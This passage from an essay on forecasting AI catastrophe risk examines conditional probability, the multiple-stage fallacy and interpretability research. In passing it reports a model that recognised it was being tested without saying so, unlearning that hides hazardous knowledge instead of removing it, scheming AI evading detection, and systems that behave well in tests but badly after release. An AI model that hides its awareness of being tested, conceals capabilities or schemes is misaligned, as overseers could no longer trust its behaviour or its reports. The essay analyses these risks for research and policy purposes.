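In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons predict anything. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and another model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This is a fairly easy test, because the comparison was with random text, most of which looks nothing like what a given neuron responds to. But Tigges and colleagues also switched neurons off and simulated them from their descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. A method that only produces plausible stories would probably fail this second test. They accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

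In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, which connects two topics that otherwise look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

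Opacity, as defined here, is the difficulty of predicting what a system will do, and knowing what its neurons do is only part of making that prediction. A list of every employee's duties wouldn't tell an outsider what a company will do next year. Audits of whole models are closer to what developers and regulators need.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns the original model's activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it found cases where the model had recognized that it was being tested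 but hadn't said so. This casts doubt on the tests, but it also means that people could see something the model's words didn't reveal.

A second Anthropic post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose. The post also reports that most of the tested methods for "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide the knowledge instead. A regulator who could only ask such a model questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone.

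A LessWrong commenter, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is not convinced that this work will make AI safer. The commenter praises Goodfire's research but says outsiders have no idea whether the techniques apply to AI companies' models with non-public architectures. The commenter also recalls that one aim of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour, including in models nobody has built yet. H and F concern systems built as late as 2070, so anticipating behaviour in future models matters more for P(O) than the share of neurons people can read today.

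Good news can be double-counted as easily as bad news. The four papers and posts about neurons from Goodfire and Anthropic, plus the one by Arora and colleagues, provide at most three independent reasons to lower P(O), because Cammarata is also an author of the second Goodfire paper and the same two researchers wrote both Anthropic posts. Suppose each independent source halves the odds of opacity, which is generous. Starting from 50%, three sources lower P(O) to 11%, while treating all five as independent lowers it to 3%. In the model, the chance of both H and F is 12% with three sources and 8% with five.

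### What changes if opacity becomes less likely

Suppose the forecaster responds more cautiously and lowers P(O) from 50% to 30%, leaving the rest of the model alone.

| Chance of opacity | Alignment hard | Institutions fail | Institutions fail if alignment is hard | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 41% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 69% | 31% |
| 30% | 35% | 45% | 60% | 21% |
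| 10% | 25% | 35% | 44% | 11% |

The chance of hard alignment falls by 10 percentage points, and so does the chance of institutional failure. P(F|H) also falls, because fewer of the remaining hard worlds are opaque (60% instead of 78%). A forecaster who assumes that better interpretability affects only alignment difficulty might lower P(H) to 35% but leave P(F|H) at 69%. They would then estimate the chance of both problems at 24% instead of 21%, missing about a third of the improvement.

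In the model, AI is equally opaque to everyone. But tools like these need access to an AI system's internals, which its developer has and a regulator may not. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire. If the best tools end up inside AI companies, developers may understand systems that regulators don't.

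If only developers can understand the AI in the 20 worlds that are no longer opaque, alignment is hard in 20% of those worlds, as it is wherever developers understand their systems, but institutions still fail in 80% of them. The overall chance of both H and F is then 23%, compared with 21% if regulators understand the systems too. The difference is small because alignment is easy in most of the 20 worlds. It would probably be even smaller in reality, since managers can act on what their developers tell them.

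A bigger worry is that people will think they understand AI when they don't. Managers and regulators might relax because of an explanation that would fit a random network just as well, or because a model has hidden its dangerous knowledge rather than lost it, while the system stays as opaque as before. Suppose interpretability research lowers P(O) to 40%, but false confidence raises the failure rate in opaque worlds from 80% to 95%. The chance of both H and F then falls from 31% to only 30%, when it would have fallen to 26% without the false confidence.

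## What does the multiple-stage-fallacy critique say about this error?

People who suspect that a product of probabilities is too small often call it a multiple-stage fallacy. The name comes from a 2016 Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which he describes someone who lists several stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He thinks three things usually go wrong: people multiply marginal probabilities where they need conditional ones, they forget that the outcome could come about in other ways, and they give every stage a middling probability. Only the first is the error discussed here.

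### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Trump led the polls, but Silver listed six stages that he still had to survive. A later wiki article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, names them as free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation and endgame. Silver explained that giving Trump a 50% chance at each stage results in a 2% chance overall (more precisely, 1.6%), in a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015).

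By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Two more at 50% each would give him a 25% chance, but prediction market prices implied 74%. Yudkowsky suggests that bettors must have assumed roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention.

Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate in August might have been reasonable. He objects to the idea that Trump, after surviving four stages, would still have only an even chance at each of the remaining two. Replacing the combined 25% for those two stages with 74% raises the August estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%, if the first four stages stay at 50%. The MetaFilter thread *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as later saying that 2% or 5% was too low, and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate.

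The market price is a rough benchmark. According to Political Wire's *Trump has to win on first ballot* (2016), Silver noted at the start of April that Trump's chances on the betting site Betfair had dropped from about 70% to 56% in about a week, but he thought the prices made little sense. Bettors gave a 63% chance that the convention would need more than one ballot. For Trump to reach 56%, he had to win at least 30% of those longer contests. Silver thought he would probably lose them, but 56% is still more than twice 25%.

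A bigger problem with the comparison is that bettors in March knew not only that Trump had passed four stages, but also how many votes he had won and who had dropped out. Someone could have conditioned perfectly in August and still arrived at a probability well below the market's March price.

### Did Silver forget to condition?

Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably made this error, and others have said so with more confidence. In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) argue that Silver treated the stages as independent, when the same strengths help a candidate at every stage and each win builds momentum. They add that every candidate faces a series of hurdles, so the same method would give each of them about 2%. For 17 candidates at 1.6% each, the total is only 27%, although somebody had to win. The comparison isn't exact, since some of the stages were specific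 to Trump. In Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, the statistician Peter Bruce also blames an assumption of independence, but points out that success at one stage can lower the odds at the next as well as raise them.

Silver's own words suggest that he did condition, at least in part, though his numbers were still too low. He gave Trump a 50% chance of "surviving each subsequent stage", which sounds like a conditional probability, because a candidate who has already lost has no later stages to survive. He also wrote that if Trump "made it this far", the party would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating him. This assumes that Trump has passed the earlier stages, and it is an argument for negative dependence, because the party would fight harder the closer he got.

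Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they need conditional probabilities find it hard to update far enough on a surprise they have only imagined. For example, they can easily picture Trump winning early states, but find it harder to work out what else would probably be true of the Republican Party if he did.

Silver's later forecasts fit this explanation. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his list: 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December, and 12% to 13% in early January. Nobody had voted by early January, so at least four stages remained. Four stages at 50% each give 6%, so Silver must by then have been giving Trump about 60% or more per stage. Watching Trump survive apparently raised Silver's estimates more than imagining it had, though he had also seen five more months of polls.

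Updating too little on H when estimating F is a milder version of multiplying marginals. The forecaster from the earlier examples gives H a 40% chance and thinks institutions would fail in 50% of all worlds and 80% of hard ones, so the correct joint probability is 40% × 80% = 32%. If the forecaster supposes that alignment is hard but moves only halfway from 50% to 80%, the result is 40% × 65% = 26%. This is closer to 32% than the marginal product of 20% is, but still too low. The next section covers experiments on how far people actually move when they suppose something.

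### Other routes to the outcome

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes models in which a disaster requires several conditions together from models in which any one of them is enough. The disaster is at most as likely as its least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as likely as its most likely condition in a disjunctive one. A model can also combine both structures.

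Anyone who gives P(H and F) as the chance of catastrophe is using a conjunctive model. To include catastrophes that happen without H or without F, they have to add up the chance of catastrophe across all four combinations of H and F. The chances of catastrophe in this table are invented.

| | Worlds | Chance of catastrophe | Worlds with a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment hard, institutions fail | 32 | 50% | 16.0 |
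| Alignment hard, institutions cope | 8 | 5% | 0.4 |
| Alignment easy, institutions fail | 18 | 10% | 1.8 |
| Alignment easy, institutions cope | 42 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Total | 100 | | 18.6 |

Counting only the top row lowers the estimate from 18.6% to 16%. Multiplying marginals, a separate mistake, changes the four numbers of worlds to 20, 20, 30 and 30, which lowers the total to 14.3% even when every row is included. A forecaster who makes both mistakes gets 10%, and correcting one doesn't correct the other.

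A missed route and a failure to condition can be hard to tell apart in a real case. The wiki article gives Trump's sixth stage as an example of a route that Silver missed, because Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no fight at the convention. But a forecaster could get the same result by conditioning. A candidate with a clear majority of delegates has close to a 100% chance of surviving the convention, so assigning 50% to that stage is a mistake even if the list of stages is fine.

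### Middling numbers

Yudkowsky also objects that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle, so adding stages can push the probability of anything towards zero. He thinks the danger is greatest for people who have read about overconfidence, since they have learned to distrust figures like 90%. A motivated sceptic will also be tempted to list more stages. Setting the probability of every stage too low makes the forecaster overconfident that the outcome won't happen.

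Reluctance to assign high probabilities lowers the final estimate more when there are more stages. Somebody who won't go above 80% for any stage can give an outcome at most 64% with two stages, 26% with six and 11% with ten. To reach the 74% that bettors gave Trump, they would have to assign 86% to each of two stages, or 95% to each of six.

With H and F as the only stages, refusing to go above 80% therefore matters only to someone who thinks one of the two probabilities is higher than that. The forecaster's 40% and 80% are both within the limit. Multiplying marginals can still make this forecaster's answer more than a third too low, so having only two premises doesn't prevent that error.

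Middling numbers can also make an estimate too high. Someone who believes P(H) and P(F|H) are both 5%, but is reluctant to write anything below 20%, will report a 4% chance of both when their beliefs imply 0.25%.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's post ends with an example that he calls "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, which freezes people when they die so that future technology might revive them, would work. He listed about 30 things that could go wrong and concluded that success was unlikely. Yudkowsky accused him of ignoring conditional probabilities and other routes to success, and of inviting middling probabilities.

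Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered that his probabilities had been conditional, as a footnote to his original estimate explained. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business was the chance that society doesn't collapse but the company fails anyway. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought they barely mattered. He gave physical revival, without scanning the brain and simulating it, less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are so toxic. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

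Kaufman conceded some points. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises in a row and absorb what they would mean, and he considers this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post shows how this difficulty might have affected Kaufman's estimate. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later problems less likely. It is hard to trace such explanations through 30 stages.

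So Yudkowsky was wrong to say that Kaufman hadn't conditioned, but his point about updating too little may still apply.

Kaufman also defends estimating in stages generally. He says businesses get decent results, much better than a single guess, when they estimate this way what share of a website's visitors will buy something. This example gives less support to forecasts about cryonics or AI, which have no comparable data. A business can count how many people reached the payment page and how many of those paid, so it can measure conditional probabilities rather than having to imagine them. Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, which is reasonable given that Yudkowsky had offered only two.

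### Is it a fallacy to use stages?

For three events, the product rule becomes

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

and it extends to any number of events in the same way. This is the chain rule. It is a theorem, so with correct conditional probabilities the answer is the same whether someone divides an outcome into two stages or 20. If a person's estimate shrinks as they add stages, some of their probabilities contradict one another. The contradiction doesn't show which ones are wrong, and the estimate with fewer stages isn't automatically the better one.

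Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" makes it unclear whether the fallacy is using stages or making mistakes while using them. Yudkowsky encourages the first reading when he says that he has never reasoned this way and doesn't recommend it, but his arguments support only the second. They are reasons to check how somebody chose the numbers, which a critic can't do merely by counting the stages.

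Carlsmith took the critique seriously in his 2021 report, and lists three ways in which giving conditional probabilities to many premises might bias the result:

- People may find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.
- The result may depend too much on the number of premises, for instance because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability.
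- The conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false.

But Carlsmith adds that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen for the conclusion to be true. This is a real danger because some outcomes do need many things to go a certain way, and people often commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a combination of events more likely than one of the events alone. He also notes that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

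Carlsmith made a shorter version of his argument, which leaves out the premise about incentives, partly to test whether the number of premises was affecting his estimate. It has three premises instead of six and gives 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the original. If a reluctance to use high numbers had lowered his original estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one. The test is weak because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to make the versions agree, and he doubts that the exercise does much to remove bias.

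He accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. But he says he would be a lot less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false, so he evidently thinks these scenarios add little risk.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe. He thought even this was a bit low, partly because he hadn't properly allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy. But he attributed the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% to real disagreement about AI. Middling numbers alone couldn't explain it, since someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can still reach 51% with three premises.

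### When conditioning lowers the estimate

Conditioning raises the estimate only if the dependence is positive. Readers could miss this because all of Yudkowsky's complaints are about probabilities that come out too small. In the earlier example with negative dependence, the marginal product was 20.8% and the correct answer was 16%. A forecaster who moves only halfway from P(F) to P(F|H), from 52% to 46%, gets 18.4%, which is still too high.

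Silver's argument about the Republican Party had this form, and he was wrong about how the party would respond. His mistake is a reason to be cautious about expecting institutions to rally at the last moment, but it isn't evidence that they never do.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 a philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He had no wish to sound reassuring, and called a risk of that size insane. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate was an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. It has five stages:

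| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal training makes them aligned | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Other methods make them aligned | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| People shut them down after a near miss | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

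The 40% in the fourth row is the closest thing here to P(F|H), but it is conditional on alignment having failed, not just on alignment being hard.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because he had explicitly supposed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also argued that his case was unlike Silver's, because a candidate who has passed three stages will very likely pass the rest, but a misaligned AI that gives no warning isn't guaranteed to kill everyone.

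Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, and that the review avoids the most obvious mistakes. But he says a person can tell themselves they are conditioning and still not do it. He thinks all three of Yudkowsky's complaints apply.

On middling numbers, Harms objects to the review's remark that anyone who takes "the outside view on each step" will find many of the steps uncertain. He thinks general uncertainty is a bad guide to the probability of a very specific stage. As a parody, he divides humanity's survival over the next hundred years into a hundred one-year stages and gives each a 99% chance of survival, which yields a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The method can therefore exaggerate a risk or hide it, depending on whether the stages lead to survival or to disaster. Writing 50% for every stage of the five-stage estimate would have given 3.1%, close to the 2.6% that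 Bentham's Bulldog reached, but he didn't use 50% throughout and gives reasons for each of his numbers.

The other routes Harms mentions are misuse, a gradual loss of human control, and a single rogue system that holds humanity hostage while most other systems are aligned. Bentham's Bulldog accounts for misuse separately, at 8%. The rogue system is a better objection, because the second stage requires only that the large majority of systems are aligned, and one misaligned system could still exist when that condition is met.

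### Counting the same method twice

Harms's best evidence concerns conditioning. The third stage assumes that normal training has failed to align the systems. But one of the reviewer's reasons for optimism at that stage is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. Reinforcement learning was also the main reason for expecting normal training to work.

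An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose normal training works in 70 of 100 worlds. Other methods also work in 70, but normal training already works in 58 of those. The other methods therefore work in only 12 of the 30 worlds where they are needed, a failure rate of 60%. A forecaster who assumes they work 70% of the time and gives them a 30% chance of failure has used the marginal probability instead of the conditional one.

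The review had discussed RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the responses that people prefer. When Harms posted his reply on the forum LessWrong as *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a commenter, 1a3orn, objected that the reviewer was using the term loosely for all the ordinary alignment methods that companies now have. Harms added a note admitting that, if so, much of his section on normal training might fail. It would, but the charge of double counting would become stronger, because the more methods the second stage covers, the more of them have already failed by the third, and the fewer are left to justify another 70%.

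### Near misses and shutdown

The fourth stage is about institutions. Bentham's Bulldog expects misaligned systems to try something terrible before they are powerful enough to succeed, and thinks there is a 60% chance that people would then shut them down. When Harms asked what the smallest sufficient warning would be, Bentham's Bulldog suggested a first murder by an AI or a long-running criminal enterprise.

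Harms replies that five things have to go right: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He then borrows the review's line that if each of five things has an 80% chance, the chance of all of them is about one in three. He considers 60% "insanely overconfident".

But this is also a multiple-stage argument, and it gives every step the same middling probability. The five steps are also far from independent. People who have united against an AI must already have noticed it, and a world that had just fought and beaten one would probably want a ban. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 59%, almost exactly the 60% that Harms rejects. His list is useful because it makes clear how much the 60% estimate assumes, but it doesn't show that the right number is 33%.

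Harms has a stronger argument about the third stage, where Bentham's Bulldog hopes that developers will catch a scheming AI by reading its reasoning. Harms asks how noticing the problem would solve it, and says that if it would help mainly by frightening people into stopping, it belongs with the bans and shutdowns. How well people can see what an AI is doing affects both alignment and shutdown, so the two tend to succeed or fail together. If alignment has failed despite such tools, the tools probably don't work very well, and people are then less likely to recognize a near miss.

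Bentham's Bulldog could reply that failed alignment produces more near misses, which would raise the chance of a shutdown. The earlier discussion of warning shots gave reasons to doubt that this effect is the larger one, but neither he nor Harms weighs the two effects against each other. Calling the 60% conditional doesn't resolve this, because the number should depend on why alignment failed.

### What the correction is worth

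If Harms is roughly right about both stages, conditioning properly raises the chance of no successful shutdown from 40% to 70%, and the chance that other alignment methods fail from 30% to 60%.

| | Other methods fail | No successful shutdown | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original estimate | 30% | 40% | 2.6% |
| Shutdown corrected | 30% | 70% | 4.5% |
| Both corrected | 60% | 70% | 9.1% |

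Two changes, neither extreme, make the risk three and a half times as high. Anyone who used the original figure to decide how much society should spend on prevention could be badly wrong.

The corrected estimate is still far from the book's conclusion. Even if normal training were certain to fail, the other corrected numbers would give a 30% chance of catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog and MIRI disagree mostly about AI, above all about whether present training methods produce systems that are really aligned or only look aligned. Harms expects that question to be the hardest to resolve.

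He suggests replacing the five stages with two. People might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, and if they do build it, things might be fine. With the original numbers, moving the successful shutdowns into the first stage leaves the total at 2.6%, as the chain rule guarantees, but the change can still help as a check. The five stages imply about a 3% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is built and nobody shuts it down. If Bentham's Bulldog estimated that chance directly and got 15%, he would know that either the 15% or at least one of his five numbers had to change.

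## Do people condition correctly when asked to, and how can they check?

Several reviewers of Carlsmith's 2021 report gave their own probabilities for its six premises. In an informal analysis of their answers, 13 of the 15 pairs of premises were positively correlated, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high ones too.

The 15 correlations aren't independent. If they were, and each had an even chance of being positive, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time. A single reviewer who gives high numbers throughout, as Soares did, pushes up all 15 at once. The analyst says to put almost no trust in the analysis. To compare Soares's three-premise version with the others, the analyst split each of his two 95% estimates into equal factors, which gave him 97% or 98% for each of the last five premises.

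Even a strong correlation across forecasters between their probabilities for H and F wouldn't show that any one of them believes H and F are dependent. Suppose three forecasters give H and F probabilities of 20% and 30%, 50% and 60%, and 80% and 90%. Their answers are perfectly correlated, yet each of them may think that the difficulty of alignment has no effect on whether institutions fail. Now suppose ten forecasters all think institutions would fail in 80% of hard worlds and 30% of easy ones, and agree about P(H). Their answers don't vary and so can't be correlated, although each of them believes that H and F are strongly dependent.

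The correlation does matter to someone who can't tell which of the three forecasters is right. If they give each a one-third chance of being right, their P(H) is 50% and their P(F) is 60%, but their probability of both is 36%, not the 30% they would get by multiplying. Hard alignment would be evidence that the gloomiest forecaster was right about institutions as well.

The reviewers' correlations may come from general attitudes. Someone who expects AI to advance in sudden jumps will probably expect both hard alignment and a successful takeover. Someone who thinks incentives usually beat caution will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly. This suggests how conditioning could go wrong. A person may suppose that alignment is hard while keeping the outlook that made hard alignment seem unlikely. Their estimate for institutions will then barely change.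 Yudkowsky also worried about updating too little. The correlations don't mean that the reviewers failed to condition, since each of their numbers was supposed to take the earlier premises as given.

### What people do with pairs of events

Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Naive Probability*, asked people recruited online about pairs of real possibilities. One pair was a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon in the next decade and a substantial decrease in terrorism over the same period. Judges had already decided that one event in each pair raised or lowered the other's probability, so multiplying the marginals would be a mistake.

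In the first experiment, 42 people estimated the chance of each of two events and the chance of both, in varying orders. When they had already estimated the two events separately, their answer for both was within 12.5% of the product on 42% of trials, compared with 25% when they estimated the chance of both first. With a margin that wide, some of the matches are probably coincidences, but coincidence wouldn't explain why the order mattered. A forecaster asked for P(H), then P(F), then the chance of both also has two numbers ready to multiply.

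People also often average the probabilities of two events when estimating the chance of both. On average, they gave a 19% chance that millions of people would live past 100, a 52% chance that genetics would end the shortage of replacement organs, and a 22% chance of both. That is impossible, because the chance of both can't be higher than the chance of either one. Averaging a 40% chance of hard alignment and a 50% chance of institutional failure would give 45%, but the joint probability can't exceed 40%.

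So laypeople err in both directions. Multiplying the chances of two events at least gives a possible value for the chance of both. People's estimates for each event and for both contradicted one another on 61% of trials when they estimated the chance of both first, and on 46% when they estimated it last. Some of this improvement probably came from people assuming the events were independent, which the judges had ruled out.

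In another experiment, 43 people estimated P(A), P(B|A), P(B) and P(A|B), in that order. A forecaster needs these four numbers to calculate a joint probability in both orders. On 24% of trials, the first three estimates were inconsistent, for example because P(A) times P(B|A) was higher than P(B). All but one person gave inconsistent estimates at least once.

The first three numbers determine the fourth, but the implied values explained only 2% of the variation in people's answers. Capping the impossible values raised this to 29%. On 15% of trials, people gave the same figure for P(B|A) and P(A|B).

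Most answers for P(B|A) were consistent with participants simply taking P(B) and moving it one step up or down. For pairs where the judges thought A made B more likely, the average P(B|A) was nevertheless lower than the average P(B), at 39% compared with 43%. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that participants may have disagreed with the judges about some of the pairs.

Nobody knows the right conditional probabilities for events like these, so a small adjustment may be correct. The contradictions are stronger evidence of error, because contradictory answers can't all be right, whatever the facts about terrorism.

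It is less clear that conditional probabilities are the hard part. In *What makes intensional estimates of probabilities inconsistent?*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2011) had 19 people estimate three probabilities that together determined a fourth, which they also estimated. The fourth estimate was off by 24 percentage points on average if none of the first three was conditional, and by 43 points if at least one was. But a similar study didn't reproduce the trend. In another of their experiments, a different small group was off by only 16 points on the same set of questions without conditionals, so the results vary a good deal from group to group.

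### Tests of AI forecasters

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of related questions without letting it see its earlier answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this approach to test the product rule in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked models separately for P(A), P(B|A) and P(A and B), and counted a set of answers as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed on 41% of the sets based on prediction-market questions and 66% of those based on news stories.

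Models that did badly on this check also tended to forecast badly. The correlation was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions, higher than for nearly all of the other nine checks. This is partly because more capable models do better at both. The product rule is also harder to satisfy by accident. A model that answers 50% to every question will pass several of the other checks but fail this one, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

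These models are now old. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced its violations on the same benchmark.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on the rule of total probability, which links P(F) to P(F|H) and P(F|not H). The models read a short set of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate conversations, they then estimated the chance of an event, of each hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. The best two, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were off by less than 2 percentage points on average.

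This is much better than people did in the earlier experiments, but the questions had calculable answers. All seven models were nearly perfect when the records stated every probability and the question wasn't about a claim with several connected parts. Some of the weaker models struggled most when the evidence was described in words and the claim had several connected parts, as claims about AI risk do. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average inconsistency on those questions was equivalent to about 15 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

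Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from contradictory ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini were equally inconsistent on a single wording, and rewording changed both models' results a lot. But GLM's inconsistency was mostly instability, which averaging several answers would reduce, while part of Gemini's inconsistency remained across wordings. A person who fails a consistency check could also reword the question and answer it again before deciding that their beliefs conflict.

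Seeing related answers together seems to make it much easier to keep them consistent. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave three models groups of related forecasting questions and checked the answers against rules simpler than the product rule, such as that the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. When the models answered the questions in separate conversations, nearly every combination of model and rule produced contradictions in more than half of the scenarios. When they answered all the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30.

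*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured inconsistency by how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against a model's probabilities. The paper's main model became more inconsistent when questions were added about what two stocks would do jointly. It also became much more inconsistent when told to count past returns and then adjust the result, so sensible-looking procedures don't always help.

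### How much carries over to AI risk

The people in these experiments took about 12 seconds to estimate a conditional probability, whereas Carlsmith wrote a long report, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often careful forecasters make the same mistakes. Expertise may not fully prevent these mistakes, though. Khemlani and colleagues asked 30 cognitive scientists who had published on probability what limits P(A) and P(B) place on P(B|A), and only a handful knew.

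In some ways the events were a good match for H and F, since they were one-off political and scientific possibilities with no past cases to count. The AI forecasters mostly answered questions that could be scored within months or whose answers could be calculated.

Nobody will be able to score P(F|H) and P(F|not H) in that way, because there is only one history of AI. People can still check whether their probabilities are consistent, but that is a much weaker standard. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is consistent. Consistent forecasters have been more accurate on questions with known answers, but this may not hold for questions about events decades away.

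### Checks with pencil and paper

People multiply the marginals more often when they already have both, so a forecaster can estimate P(H) first, then P(F|H) and P(F|not H), and P(F) last.

Before estimating P(F|H), it may help to describe a particular world in which alignment is hard, because a specific description is harder to skip over than the words "suppose alignment is hard". In one such world, it is 2045, and every known training method produces systems that behave well in tests and badly a few months after release. Three companies can build such systems, the leader is four months ahead, and a reliable fix would take three years. The forecaster then has to decide what the leader's board would do, and what its rivals would do if the leader waited.

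A vivid story can also make failure seem too likely, so the forecaster should write a second one in which alignment is just as hard but institutions cope. Someone who thought H unlikely should also give more weight to what people who expected hard alignment think about institutions, because in both stories those people were right about alignment. None of the experiments above tested this exercise, so the case for it is only that it addresses people's tendency to suppose something without working out what else would be true.

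Forecasters can next write P(F|H) and P(F|not H) side by side. A forecaster who writes 50% for both is claiming that companies would be as likely to skip three years of safety work as two weeks of it. They might have a reason for this, but they now have to explain it. If they write 80% and 30% and think alignment has a 40% chance of being hard, P(F) has to be 50%. If they separately estimated P(F) at 35%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

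Asking about worlds where "alignment is easy" is probably better than asking about worlds where "H is false", as long as the forecaster remembers that "easy" here includes moderately difficult alignment. In one of the 2011 experiments, the average error was 16 percentage points when all the initial questions were about things happening, and 34 points when two or three were about things not happening.

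Filling in all four combinations of H and F, like the 32, 8, 18 and 42 worlds in the main example, can reveal probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster puts P(H) at 80%, P(F|H) at 80% and P(F) at 50%. Out of 100 worlds, 64 would be hard worlds where institutions fail, but institutions fail in only 50 worlds overall, which leaves minus 14 for the easy ones. In general, P(F|H) can't be higher than P(F) ÷ P(H), which here is 62.5%. When P(H) is lower than P(F), as in the main example, this limit is above 100% and doesn't restrict P(F|H).

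### Multiplying in both orders

A forecaster can also apply the product rule from both sides and compare the results. Suppose they say:

- P(H) = 0.4
- P(F|H) = 0.8
- P(F) = 0.5
- P(H|F) = 0.45

Starting from H gives a joint probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, while starting from F gives 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. They can't both be right, though either pair of numbers would look fine if published alone. The forecaster can restore consistency by changing any one of the four numbers.

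| Number to change | Stated | Needed | Chance of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment is hard, if institutions fail | 45% | 64% | 32% |
| Institutions fail | 50% | 71% | 32% |
| Institutions fail, if alignment is hard | 80% | 56% | 22.5% |
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 28% | 22.5% |

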